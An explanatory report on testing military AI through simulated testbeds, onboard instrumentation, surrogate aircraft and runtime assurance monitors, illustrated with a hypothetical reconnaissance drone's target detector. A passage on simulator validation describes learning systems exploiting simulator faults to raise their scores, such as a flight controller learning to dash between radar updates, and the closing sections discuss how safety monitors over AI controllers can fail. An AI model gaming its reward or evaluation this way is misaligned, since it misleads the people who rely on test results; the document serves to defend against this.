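# Testing military AI with testbeds, onboard instrumentation and accumulated performance evidence

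## Why military AI needs continuous testing

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out whether a system is fit for use. Testing measures how the system behaves, and evaluation judges what the measurements mean for its use. They have traditionally done most of this work before fielding, the point at which ordinary units receive the system. This suits systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI) badly, because nobody can try them beforehand in every situation they will meet, and their software, users and surroundings keep changing after fielding. Testers therefore run the AI repeatedly in testbeds, which are controlled environments or platforms built for measurement. They also fit instruments that record what it detected and decided, and accumulate evidence from trials, exercises and operations. The United States has published the most on the subject, so most of the documented practice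 is American.

### Testing a conventional missile

The specification for a hypothetical ground-launched missile requires it to land within 10 metres of the aim point at any range from 15 to 70 kilometres, in heat, cold and rain.

*Developmental testing* takes place during design and engineering. Engineers burn the motor on a stand, shake the guidance unit, fire missiles at the shortest and longest ranges and compare each result with the specification. If a fin flutters, they redesign it and fire again. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, similarly describes traditional testing as repeating a test, measuring the response and comparing it with the documented specification.

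In *operational testing*, typical soldiers load, aim and fire the missile under conditions as close to combat as a test range allows, and testers judge whether the unit can carry out its mission. A missile that meets every numerical requirement can still fail this test, for instance because a crew in winter gloves cannot enter coordinates fast enough.

The US Air Force has long treated developmental and operational testing as separate phases. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study the Air Force requested, an aircraft system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes goes to the field. The Air Force then declares "full operational capability", often some years later, which marks the end of testing and development.

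It is reasonable to stop testing a missile after it passes if two conditions hold. First, the missiles in the depot must have the same parts and software as the one that passed. Second, performance must change smoothly between the tested points, so that good shots at 15, 40 and 70 kilometres support a claim about 55. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses the term *performance envelope* for the limits within which a system behaves in this way. Engineers usually know where the exceptions lie. For example, they know from physics to expect abrupt changes near the speed of sound.

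### A drone with a target detector

We can compare the missile with a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that films farmland with a video camera. In each video frame, an onboard target detector draws a box around anything it classifies as an armoured vehicle. An operator at a ground station confirms or rejects each box. Confirmed sightings go to a headquarters, which may order a strike. Every two months the manufacturer issues a new version of the detector.

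The detector is an *AI model*, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) defines as a component that produces outputs from inputs by computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques. The *AI-enabled system* consists of the airframe, camera, radio link, detector, ground station and operator. A model can do well in bench tests while the system does badly. The manufacturer may have made the model less accurate by compressing it to fit the drone's small processor, the radio link may delay the detections, or the operator may have stopped looking closely after a dull hour. For this reason, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module may not track its performance in operations. The National Academies committee also separates an AI element such as a detector, which testers can try in isolation, from a "joint cognitive system", in which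 neither the human nor the machine could do the job alone. It rates joint systems the hardest to test because they include a human.

The detector learned to recognize tanks from many thousands of images in which people had marked the vehicles. Developers gave these images to a learning algorithm, which adjusted the model until its outputs matched the marks. The images are the *training data*, and the marks serve as *ground truth*, a record of what was actually there. *Test data* are marked images that developers keep out of training. Testers use them to score the finished model, because a model may do well on the images it learned from and badly on new ones. Developers and testers share the ordinary test data, so the Department of Defense manual also provides for an independent set that developers never receive.

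Suppose testers fly the drone over 1,000 patches of ground, 50 of which hold an armoured vehicle, and sort the results into a *confusion matrix*:

| | Vehicle present | No vehicle present |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector draws a box** | 40 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) |
| **Detector draws no box** | 10 (false negatives) | 930 (true negatives) |

*Precision* is the share of boxes that are right (40 of 60, or 67%). *Recall* is the share of vehicles that the detector found (40 of 50, or 80%). Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 97%, but it is less informative than either figure because a detector that never drew a box would score 95%. The Department of Defense guidebook gives a more extreme example, a model that is almost perfectly accurate but useless because it always predicts that no terrorist attack is coming.

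There is a trade-off between precision and recall. If developers lower the threshold at which the detector draws a box, it finds more vehicles but also boxes more tractors. Some summary scores, such as the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), weigh the two equally. According to the guidebook, decision makers on most real missions do not weigh them equally, because some levels of precision or recall are unacceptable however good the other figure is.

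The figures also depend on where the detector is used. Over a quieter district, where 5 patches in 1,000 hold a vehicle, the same detector with the same error rates produces about 4 correct boxes and 21 false ones. Precision falls from 67% to 16% although the software has not changed. A performance claim therefore means little without its *operating conditions*, meaning the tasks, terrain, weather, sensors, adversary behaviour and users to which it applies.

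### What changes when behaviour comes from data

A few dozen well-chosen shots can cover the missile's envelope. The detector's performance might depend on ten things: vehicle type, camouflage, crop, season, light, cloud, dust, altitude, camera angle and decoys. With five settings of each, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At ten minutes a flight, testing each one once would take about 186 years.

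Engineers can test a missile despite the many combinations of conditions it faces, because they can interpolate between test points. Interpolation breaks down with machine learning, where a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that unacceptable performance may turn up intermittently throughout the conditions of interest, not just at their edges. In most cases no theory predicts where a detector's performance will change abruptly, as theory does for a missile near the speed of sound. Standard statistical test designs assume a continuous response between test points, so they tend to make such a system look more predictable than it is. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, with a deliberate search for failures in which each result guides the next trial.

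Repeating a test is also harder. The drone's detector may well return the same box for the same image every time, but the images differ on every flight because the light shifts and the airframe shakes. Training adds more randomness, since the same training data can produce different models on different runs. One successful flight is therefore only a sample, and testers have to estimate how often the system fails. How many flights it takes to say anything about a rare failure is a separate statistical problem.

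The next version of the drone's detector has been trained on new pictures of snow and finds vehicles in snow more reliably. It may also have become worse over stubble fields, and nobody can tell by reading the code. Testers have to repeat earlier tests to see whether anything that worked has stopped working, which is called *regression testing*. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated web page, calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past". That is true of systems that go on learning while in use. It slightly overstates the case for the drone, because its detector stays the same between releases, but a test result now describes the current product for a shorter time.

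Even when a detector's software stays the same, its inputs come to differ from the data developers used to train and test it, for example when the enemy hangs nets on its vehicles or the harvest alters the fields. This is called *data drift*. The National Academies committee considers it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

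People change as well. An operator who has seen the system make forty correct detections may begin to confirm without looking, and one who has seen it mistake ten tractors for tanks may ignore a real tank. Units also find new uses for their equipment. The Defense Science Board reported that troops in Iraq and Afghanistan used unmanned systems in ways that neither the engineers nor the requirements process had anticipated, with great benefits, but also that autonomous systems are often brittle in new uses. It added that, at that time, no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release to the field. Prototypes had gone to war first because demand was urgent. In practice, programs had already departed from the sequence of developmental test, operational test and fielding, for reasons that had little to do with machine learning.

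The logic of testing still holds for AI. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) list four steps that remain the same: identify the system's tasks, choose measurable outcomes, identify the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and pick test points that support inferences across the conditions. However, they argue that AI weakens the standard techniques for carrying out each step. This problem does not affect every system labelled AI. The Department of Defense guidebook treats expert systems and other programs that follow human-written procedures as "just software", for which ordinary software testing is enough.

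Testing continuously also widens the scope of testing, which the Department of Defense acknowledges on its web page may mean higher costs and longer schedules. No formula determines how much testing is enough. The National Academies committee says the answer depends on urgency, risk and the needs of the users, who will compare the new system with whatever they had before. Whether a detector that misses one vehicle in five is a poor product or a large improvement may depend on how many vehicles tired human observers missed.

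### From the 2012 study to the 2025 guidebooks

In a 2012 report, the Defense Science Board asked the Pentagon to create developmental and operational test techniques for the particular challenges of autonomy, a machine's ability to carry out a delegated task without outside control. The board's 2016 Summer Study on Autonomy called for new test, modelling and simulation frameworks, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov. The study proposed that testers simulate thousands of cases and then run real-world tests to check that simulated and real behaviour match.

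Two papers from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government, proposed collecting data from inside the system. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) set out ten recurring challenges and argued for "cognitive instrumentation", which means measuring the internal states of the decision-making software. In their 2020 roadmap, Porter and colleagues called for built-in data recording and for staged release of systems that are hard to certify. Supervisors would clear the least risky functions first, as they do with trainee doctors.

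The National Academies committee asked the Air Force in 2023 to test AI throughout its life, to put instruments on fielded systems and to appoint a senior "champion" with authority over AI testing. It had found that the service tested AI ad hoc, with no standard, repeatable process.

The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 turned part of this advice into procedure, above all by requiring operational testing to continue into operations and sustainment. It excludes generative AI (the technology behind chatbots) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature. In its February 2025 guidebook, the department asks programmes to involve testers from the start of development and to write requirements that a feasible test programme can check. The companion *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), published in September, covers autonomous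 systems. The department published it separately because autonomy describes what people delegate to a machine, and AI is only one way to build autonomy.

### Three questions, three tools

Suppose the drone's detector boxes a combine harvester and the operator confirms it as a tank.

Testers could have tried this safely in a *testbed* with the harvester in it. The testbed could have been a simulated wheat field, or a real one on a test range with a *surrogate platform* flying over it, an aircraft that carries the detector in place of the drone. Testers can fly over a simulated field thousands of times in different light, and a mistake there harms nobody.

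*Onboard instrumentation* helps investigators work out what the drone did and why by recording the video frame, the detector's box and confidence score, the software version and the picture on the operator's screen. From the false report alone, investigators cannot tell whether the model misclassified a clear image, dust had blurred the lens or the operator confirmed the detection out of habit, and each of these has a different remedy. Haugh and colleagues expect that without access to a system's internal states, diagnosis will be "slow at best and impossible at worst".

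The harvester error may be the first of its kind in ten flights or in ten thousand. The good results may all have come from an older version of the detector, or from spring, when no harvesters were out. Settling these questions requires a *body of evidence*, meaning all test, exercise and operational results, together with the software version and conditions behind each one. The recording of the harvester belongs in it, and can also be used in the testbed as a new scenario for the next version of the detector.

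## Simulated and mixed test environments

Engineers can rebuild the harvester incident in software and then change the height of the sun, the make of harvester or the position of a real tank parked behind it. It is difficult to show that a simulated result also holds over a real field.

### How a simulated testbed works

A simulated testbed for the drone runs in a loop. At the start of each run, a *scenario generator* places vehicles, crops and buildings and sets the weather. A *physics model* calculates how the controls and wind move the drone. For each position, a *sensor model* produces the picture the camera would record, including motion blur and electronic noise. The detector searches the picture and passes its boxes to a simulated operator, who may send the drone back for another look. The physics model then moves the drone forward in time by one video frame, a thirtieth of a second,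 and the cycle repeats.

This loop should use the system's real detector. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to run the system's exact software inside the simulation where practical. Programmes may have to negotiate access in their contracts, since manufacturers can withhold software and interface documents as intellectual property. The department also recommends simulators that the government owns and runs independently of the developer.

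Scoring is easier in simulation than in the field, where somebody has to record each vehicle's position, because the scenario generator placed the vehicles and already has their true positions. A scoring program compares each box from the detector with the vehicle's true outline. A common rule divides the area the two shapes share by the total area they cover together, and counts a detection if the ratio exceeds one half. Testers still have to write rules for awkward cases. For example, a tank entirely behind a barn should not count as a miss, because no camera could have seen it.

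If one computer simulates a ten-minute flight in one minute, a thousand computers could complete 60,000 flights an hour. They could work through the 9,765,625 combinations counted earlier in about a week instead of 186 years. The Department of Defense writes of examining "trillions of scenarios" faster than real time, but at that rate a single trillion would take about 1,900 years. Such totals are realistic only with much simpler models, such as ones that don't generate images and instead give the decision software a list of objects with some random errors added. The department also acknowledges that some decision software runs properly only in real time. In that case, the thousand computers would need over two months to work through the 9,765,625 combinations.

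Testing on office computers also hides timing faults. The detector may need 20 milliseconds per frame on a workstation but 120 on the drone's small processor, which would then process only about one frame in four. Testers therefore connect the drone's actual computer to a simulation running in real time, which is called processor-in-the-loop testing. They can also add other real parts, such as the camera, which they point at a screen showing the simulated field. Each real part removes one assumption from the model, but the test must then run in real time, and the laboratory can run only as many tests at once as its cameras or processors allow.

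### From pure simulation to a live flight

Armed forces call a test *live* where real people operate real equipment, *virtual* where real people operate simulated equipment, and *constructive* where simulated people operate simulated equipment. Live, virtual and constructive testing joins the three in one event. The Department of Defense advises programmes to begin with mostly constructive elements and bring in virtual and live ones as the system matures. For the drone, the sequence might look like this:

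| Stage | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive simulation | Detector software | Airframe, camera, terrain, operator, enemy |
| Processor in the loop | Detector on the drone's own computer | Airframe, camera, terrain, operator, enemy |
| Virtual test | The same, with a human operator at the ground station | Airframe, camera, terrain, enemy |
| Live flight against simulated threats | Complete drone, operator, radio link, terrain | Enemy vehicles and air defences |
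| Live developmental flight | Complete system, with target vehicles on a closed range | Little or nothing |

In the constructive stage, testers might find that the detector confuses harvesters with tanks when the sun is low. With the drone's own processor in the loop, they learn whether the detector's bounding boxes arrive in time to be useful. The virtual stage adds the human operator, whose behaviour must also be measured separately.

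The live flight against simulated threats is the hardest stage to build. The drone flies over an empty range while a computer on the ground simulates an enemy column and its air defences. The air defences are fairly simple to simulate, because the computer can send the ground station the same warning messages a real radar would trigger. The column is harder, because the camera cannot film vehicles that exist only in software. Engineers can draw the vehicles into each video frame before it reaches the detector, with the right size, angle and shadow. They can also bypass the detector and send ready-made detections to the operator, which is cheaper but tests only the reporting chain and the operator's response.

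Small timing errors matter here. If the drone flies at 30 metres a second and the computer receives its position a tenth of a second late, it draws each tank 3 metres from where it should be, nearly half the length of the hull. Simulators also use different conventions for describing rotation. The Department of Defense mentions this problem with Unity and Unreal Engine, two commercial game engines used for simulations. A detector that misses a badly drawn tank has not necessarily failed, so testers have to check the combined test setup before they use it to score any system.

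The next stage is live flights with real target vehicles on a closed range, where the test team controls what the drone encounters. Operational testing follows, in exercises with ordinary users. Testers can also run the later stages on a surrogate aircraft before risking the drone itself.

### Choosing the test points

Even with faster computers, testers must choose which conditions to test, because the later stages allow only a few dozen runs. Changing one factor at a time misses failures that need two causes. Suppose the detector finds 90% of vehicles in clean air under a high sun, 84% in dust under a high sun and 86% in clean air under a low sun. If the two effects simply added up, it would find 80% in dust under a low sun, but it finds only 50%, because the low sun lights up the dust and washes out the picture. Testers can find this *interaction* only by doing a run with both conditions.

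In a *designed experiment*, testers vary several factors together, following a plan that lets them separate the effect of each factor and of selected interactions. The Department of Defense counts designed experiments among the scientific test techniques that its regulations require. It recommends planning the runs in sequence, so that testers can use early results to choose the conditions for the next runs.

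*Combinatorial coverage* is the more modest goal of testing every combination of a given size at least once. Suppose the drone's tests vary six factors (vehicle type, camouflage, light, dust, altitude and camera angle), each with four settings. A full test needs 4⁶, or 4,096, runs. But many faults may need only two settings to coincide. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of settings, so there are 240 combinations to cover. Each run covers 15 of them, one for each pair of factors.

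Testing every pair of settings for six factors with four settings each takes at least 16 runs, since any two factors alone have 16 combinations. Mathematicians have shown that 16 runs can cover five such factors, but not six. A standard plan covers six factors with five settings each in 25 runs. If testers replace each factor's fifth setting with any of the other four, every pair of the remaining settings still appears. So 25 runs, about 0.6% of the full set, are enough.

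The 25 runs can cover at most 500 of the 1,280 ways to choose settings for three of the six factors, so they may well miss a fault that appears only when dust, low sun and a steep camera angle occur together. Running each combination once also gives testers little evidence of how often the detector fails under those conditions. They can repeat each of the 25 runs a thousand times with different random noise in simulation, but usually not in live flying.

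A third method, *adaptive search*, looks for the boundary between success and failure. Suppose the detector reliably finds a truck from a height of 300 metres and misses it from 1,500. Testers try 900 metres next, then keep testing the middle of whichever half contains the change. After seven runs they know the boundary to within 10 metres. This works only if there is a single boundary and the result at each height is consistent. With many factors and random outcomes, testers fit a simple statistical model to the runs made so far and place new runs where the model predicts an abrupt change or where its predictions are most uncertain. The tools that the Department of Defense lists for this work include the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, developed for unmanned vehicles, and BEAST, a boundary-exploration method for the statistics program JMP.

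Random variation can supplement these plans. In *automatic domain randomization*, which developers first used to train models, software varies the surroundings, such as the terrain, and the machine itself, such as the noise in its camera. Somebody still has to choose the ranges. If the settings never include fresh snow, the tests won't show how the system performs in it, however many are run.

Testers should also keep the results of these methods separate. An adaptive search concentrates on conditions where the detector fails, so the detector will fail much more often in those runs than on an ordinary mission. An average of both kinds of run would have no clear meaning. To estimate performance on missions, testers need to run tests under each condition in proportion to how often it occurs on those missions, or weight the results to match.

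### Checking the simulator against real flights

Validation means finding out whether a simulator is accurate enough for a particular use. For the drone, testers fly a set of live missions and record the weather, the flight path and the position of every target. They then recreate the missions in software and run the same version of the detector on both. The Department of Defense advises comparing the spread of the results as well as their mean, and analysing live and simulated data together to find where they differ.

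A simulator can match the average perfectly and still be badly wrong. Consider these invented results from 1,000 live passes over vehicles and 1,000 matching simulated ones:

| Conditions | Passes | Recall in simulation | Recall in live flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 900 | 86% | 90% |
| Dust | 100 | 80% | 44% |
| All | 1,000 | 85.4% | 85.4% |

The simulator slightly underestimates recall in clear air and greatly overestimates it in dust, and the errors cancel. But if the unit deploys in a dry month, with dust on half of its flights, the simulator predicts a recall of 83% and the actual recall will be 67%.

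Errors like this tend to be most common at the extremes of the operating conditions. Modellers fit a simulator to the data they have, which come mostly from ordinary weather and flights. Extreme conditions also introduce effects that the model leaves out, such as dust scattering sunlight into the lens. Live tests in these conditions are few because they are expensive or dangerous. If the detector finds the vehicle in five of ten live passes in heavy dust, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 19% and 81%, a range that would include almost any simulator's prediction.

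Testers should therefore compare more than detection rates. Confidence scores for each vehicle may show that the detector finds simulated tanks easily but real ones only by a narrow margin. The simulated and real images may also differ in contrast or noise. These differences matter even if the current version of the detector does not react to them, because the next version may rely on different image features. After validating a simulator with one version of a detector, testers need to make at least a brief new comparison with the next.

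The problem is worse if developers also use the simulator for training. A learning algorithm strengthens whatever improves the score, even if the improvement depends on a fault in the simulator. If simulated tanks have slightly sharper outlines than simulated tractors, the detector may learn to look for sharp outlines. It will then score very well on new simulated scenes and poorly on real ones. Software that learns by trial and reward can also exploit faults in the simulated physics, if they raise the score and there are enough training runs to come across them. For example, a flight controller trained to evade a simulated radar that updates once a second may learn to dash between updates, which would be useless against a radar that tracks continuously.

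Testing in a separate simulator from the one used for training helps, provided that the two do not share terrain, vehicle models or rendering software. Varying textures, noise and timing during training makes any single fault less useful to the system being trained. Testers can also examine surprisingly good runs, which people tend to investigate less than bad ones, and repeat them live. These measures do not prove that the simulator is free of exploitable faults, so a live comparison is still necessary.

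Under US law, an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count as operational testing, as the Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024) explains. The board agrees with this rule. It considers digital tools essential for conditions that are too numerous to test physically or that a range cannot reproduce, but it finds that models often omit real-world phenomena and that programmes do not systematically track the uncertainty in their predictions.

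Simulation is not always cheaper than physical testing. When the US Navy planned to test how the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* would withstand underwater explosions, analysts projected that modelling would cost about three times as much as the physical test. The Navy set off real explosions near the ship. This case was unusual because it involved one very large structure and very few test points, so the cost comparison may not hold for a detector that needs millions of different pictures.

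### Combining cheap and costly trials

*Fidelity* is how accurately a test represents the system and its surroundings. Multi-fidelity testing uses a few accurate trials to correct the results of many cheap ones. Suppose a detector finds 84% of vehicles in 20,000 simulated passes. Testers also make 100 live passes and recreate each one in the simulator. The detector finds 78 of the 100 vehicles live and 85 in simulation, so the simulator overstates the detection rate by 7 percentage points. Subtracting this from 84% gives a corrected estimate of 77%.

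How much the testers gain depends on how often the simulated and live results agree for the same pass. Suppose they disagree on 11 of the 100 passes, with the detector finding nine vehicles only in simulation and two only in live flight. The standard error of the corrected estimate, a measure of its likely random error, is then about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points from the 100 live passes alone. The simulations have improved the estimate about as much as another 60 live passes would have. If the simulated and live results had been unrelated, the correction would have raised the standard error to about 5.5 points, and the testers would have done better to use the live passes alone.

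*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) discusses a system much like the drone in this example. The system takes video from a small drone, detects people and vehicles with an image-recognition network called YOLOv3, follows each object from frame to frame and plots its path on an overhead map. To vary the fidelity for people, the researchers used the original video and two blurred copies. For vehicles, they used two drones, a Ryze Tello with a low-resolution camera and a Parrot ANAFI with higher resolution and better viewing angles. They also compared the models' performance on video game images and combat footage.

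One result from Seif and colleagues shows why the details of cheap early tests are worth keeping. They plotted the detector's errors on a map of the video frame and found that most missed or incorrect detections were near its edges, which an overall score would not have shown. A tester can use the map to plan later flights in which vehicles enter and leave at the side of the frame. Seif and colleagues suggest that developers pass on such summaries, because government testers often have no access to the manufacturer's raw data.

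The paper sets out a framework and does not measure how many expensive trials the cheap ones could replace. According to Seif and colleagues, testers still need ways to quantify how models differ and how that difference affects performance. Their examples also show how easily two meanings of fidelity can be confused. A simulated field cheaply imitates a real one, but a drone with a poor camera is a different system with a harder task. Its results help predict how a drone with a better camera would perform only if testers know how resolution affects detection.

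The Department of Defense's Joint Digital Autonomy Range process applies the same idea. Testers start with a small part of the system, such as the detector and its camera, and run large batches of simulations to find where it performs well and badly. They discard conditions in which it is certain to succeed or fail, since more trials there would add little information, and run the rest in slower, more accurate tests. If these results disagree with the earlier ones, the cause is usually a faulty assumption in the original simulation. The testers correct the simulation and repeat the batch before adding the next part of the system.

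The process depends on reusable tools, including validated models of vehicles and standard AI software libraries. Unmanned vehicles built on a common software framework can share these tools. The guidebook describes the range as a way of working rather than a place, and gives no site, capacity or budget for it. The department plans to add information on digital ranges in later editions.

### The Joint Simulation Environment

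The US government built a large testbed, the Joint Simulation Environment, for the F-35 fighter. Pilots sit in simulated cockpits and fly against simulated air defences and aircraft. The F-35's own flight software, adapted to run on the simulator's computers, controls the simulated jets. Eight F-35s can take part at once. The Defense Science Board presents it as a model for other testbeds, because open-air ranges cannot assemble enough realistic threats for such an aircraft and flying there may reveal its capabilities to adversaries.

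The government owns the environment and its interfaces, so other programmes can add their aircraft without redesigning it. According to the Defense Science Board, the F-22 and F-18 were already joining in 2024. A compact version runs on a small rack of computers, so other government and industry sites can integrate an aircraft before it reaches the main facility.

The Air Force's operational test centre accredited, or formally accepted, the simulator for the F-35's initial operational testing. To validate it, engineers simulated the exact missions that F-35s had flown in live tests. This is a strong method, but it can confirm the simulation only under conditions that a range can stage, which exclude the dense enemy defences for which the simulator is most valuable. Its accuracy against those defences depends on intelligence agencies' knowledge of foreign weapons and on the assumption that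 models which worked in smaller battles also work in larger ones.

Accreditation for one purpose also does not carry over to another. The Defense Science Board notes that modellers generally build only as much detail as the test objectives require. An environment with enough detail to test a fighter's radar and tactics may be inadequate for a detector that must tell tanks from harvesters in stubble. A programme that connected its drone to that environment would need new evidence that the simulated pictures were good enough to test the detector.

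### Ranges, money and shared infrastructure

Live comparisons need test ranges, and many American ranges are waiting for repairs or new facilities. In 2024 the Defense Science Board found a backlog of about $6.5 billion in unfunded military construction projects for test infrastructure. The Major Range and Test Facility Base, the core group of US military ranges, had recently received slightly more than $100 million a year for construction, a rate at which the backlog would take roughly 65 years to clear. The ranges' share of all military construction spending had averaged about 0.75% since 2000 and had recently risen to about 1.5%. These figures cover all kinds of testing and do not separate out the cost of testing AI. Because of the shortfall, the board wants a greater share of testing done in software and higher priority for range construction.

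The National Academies had reached related conclusions in a 2021 study of test ranges. According to the Defense Science Board's summary, the study called for a "range of the future" where the services could test a complete sequence from detecting a target to striking it, across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. It also called for a common operating system for simulation throughout a weapon's development, and a digital infrastructure connecting the ranges.

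Shared infrastructure would also help testers and developers work together. The National Academies committee that studied Air Force AI in 2023 concluded that testing such AI requires "radically deeper continuous technical integration" among designers, testers and users than traditional testing does. That integration is hard if each group keeps its own simulator and cannot read the others' data. The Defense Science Board recommended a data system that handles several levels of secrecy, so that results from contractors, developmental testers and operational testers can accumulate in one place.

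The Department of Defense says its Test Resource Management Center, which is responsible for test ranges, is investing in on-demand computing for programmes, automated data handling and faster ways of updating AI software during tests. The Pentagon's operational test office has also sponsored university research. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) covers projects on multi-fidelity testing and on CODEX, a tool for examining how well data cover the conditions of interest.

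In September 2025, however, the Department of Defense reported that its ranges still lacked advanced software for evaluating autonomous behaviour, and the computing power and data storage to run it. It described realistic simulation tools for autonomous systems, and the infrastructure for testing safety and cooperation between people and machines, as undeveloped or "in their infancy". Individual programmes had built most of the few existing facilities for their own use, so the next programme will probably have to pay for much of the same equipment again.

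## Aircraft and vehicles that carry the AI under test

Suppose the manufacturer adds a route planner that steers the reconnaissance drone towards whatever the detector draws a box around, for a closer look. The planner has flown thousands of hours in simulation but has never controlled a real aircraft, and the few finished drones are too valuable to risk on its first mistakes. Testers can instead install the detector and planner in a surrogate platform, such as a light aircraft that already flies reliably and has a seat for a pilot who can take over.

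### What real flights add to simulation

Real flights can expose effects that a simulator leaves out, but finding the cause of a failure may take further tests. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers trained a controller in simulation to fly a fixed-wing interceptor at a target. The first real flights went badly. The controller might not have worked outside the simulator, or the software that located the target might have given it poor information. To find out which, the researchers replaced the real target with a virtual one, a point in empty air. The interceptor flew six engagements against a stationary virtual target and eight against a moving one, and the researchers concluded that the controller had transferred successfully to real flight.

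Real flight still differed from training. In the simulator, each run stopped when the interceptor reached its target. The real aircraft flew on through the virtual target, and in three of the six stationary engagements it then manoeuvred aggressively to find the target again. On earlier flights, the controller had also received data only 10 to 20 times a second, compared with 40 to 50 in training. In one case, the researchers suspected a poor estimate of the target's position but could not confirm it because they had not recorded the estimate on that flight.

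Large programmes have the same problem. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reported no major issues when AI first flew a modified F-16 fighter, but some differences from the simulated results.

### How a surrogate platform works

The AI controls the aircraft through a defined *interface*, which specifies the data it receives and the commands it may give. The planner might receive the aircraft's position, speed and bank angle and the detector's boxes, and return a desired roll rate, climb rate and speed. The aircraft's flight-control computer converts these commands into movements of the control surfaces and rejects any command beyond its limits. Engineers can then replace the planner without changing the software that keeps the aircraft flying.

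A safety pilot sits on board with a switch that disconnects the AI. Between sorties, engineers load a new version of the planner and check it briefly on the ground before the aircraft flies again. If the planner turned the aircraft the wrong way in the morning, they may be able to test a correction in the afternoon.

The Department of Defense recommends surrogate aircraft that the government owns, with known flight characteristics, built-in instruments and a common interface, so that the same software can move from cheap aircraft to expensive ones. In its example, the software moves from simulated physics to a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to a fighter surrogate and finally to the operational platform. Early on, even a foam hobby aircraft can supply the stream of real positions and speeds that the software needs. The department also warns that good surrogates require a large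 initial investment and specialists who understand their limits.

A safety pilot is slow to intervene. If the pilot takes three seconds to notice a bad turn, judge it and take the controls, an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second travels 150 metres in that time. Test teams can therefore also use a system that takes over automatically.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

In *runtime assurance*, a separate monitor checks the AI's behaviour during operation and switches to a safe controller when the aircraft approaches a set limit. F-16s already have such a system for human pilots. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

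Suppose the surrogate flies at 50 metres a second and must not cross the edge of the test range, a straight line on the map. Runtime assurance would work as follows:

1. The *trusted monitor*, a program small enough for engineers to check line by line, reads the aircraft's position and speed without relying on the AI.
2. It compares them with a *boundary*, the last point from which a safe manoeuvre can still succeed. The boundary lies well inside the edge of the range.
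3. The *switching rule* disconnects the planner when the aircraft reaches the boundary.
4. The *backup controller* flies one simple, well-tested manoeuvre, in this case a level turn away from the edge.
5. *Return of control* to the planner follows once the aircraft is safely clear.

A simple switching rule is to take over when

**predicted time to the edge < reaction time + manoeuvre time**

The predicted time is the distance to the edge divided by the speed towards it. The reaction time might be 1.0 second: 0.2 for the latest position to arrive, 0.1 for the computation and 0.7 for the aircraft to roll into the turn. The manoeuvre time depends on how much room the turn needs. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the radius of a level turn as

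**R = V² / (g × tan φ)**

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and φ is the bank angle. At 50 metres a second and a 45-degree bank, the radius is 255 metres. An aircraft heading straight for the edge uses up those 255 metres before it is flying parallel to the edge, and it would cover them in 5.1 seconds of straight flight. The monitor must therefore take over when the predicted time falls below 6.1 seconds, at a distance of 305 metres. At 100 metres a second it would have to do so at about 1,120 metres, because the turning radius grows with the square of the speed.

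The threshold for returning control should be higher, perhaps 10 seconds. If it were also 6.1 seconds, the planner could steer back towards the edge as soon as it regained control, and the two controllers might alternate several times a second.

A gradual handover avoids abrupt switching. Singletary and colleagues built a system called Guardrails that blends the two sets of commands:

**command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command**

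The weight λ is close to 0 far from the boundary and rises to 1 at the boundary. If the pilot commands a roll of 20 degrees a second to the left, the backup commands 40 to the right and λ is 0.25, the aircraft rolls left at 5 degrees a second. The pilot in this formula can be a person or an AI.

### The costs of a monitor

According to the Department of Defense, defining a safety boundary that depends on many quantities at once and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. Wind alone can make the simple rule above fail. With a tailwind of 10 metres a second, the surrogate approaches the edge at 60 metres a second, and the monitor takes control 366 metres from the edge. The wind keeps pushing the aircraft towards the edge during the turn, so the aircraft overshoots the edge by about 34 metres. Engineers can add a margin for wind, but a larger margin means more interventions in flights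 that would have ended safely.

Guardrails also requires computing power. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now and checks that the aircraft would stay within every limit, rather than relying on a stored map of safe positions. A monitor that looks 20 seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second, 50 times a second, calculates 10,000 steps a second. If it also tries 100 possible winds each time, it calculates a million. On a small drone, this work may take processor time from the detector.

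Testers must also test the monitor itself. It can fail to intervene when it should, or intervene unnecessarily, and the backup manoeuvre has to work from any speed and attitude at which the AI might hand over control. The monitor and the AI should not depend on the same sensor, because one wrong position reading could then cause errors in both. This testing can still be worthwhile because one monitor can supervise many versions of the AI. The department expects runtime assurance to let testers explore riskier behaviour than they otherwise could.

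### What an intervention reveals

Each intervention records a situation in which the AI brought the aircraft to a boundary, and engineers can look for what those situations have in common, such as a box close to the edge of the range. But they can't see what the AI would have done without the intervention, and the planner may have been about to turn away by itself.

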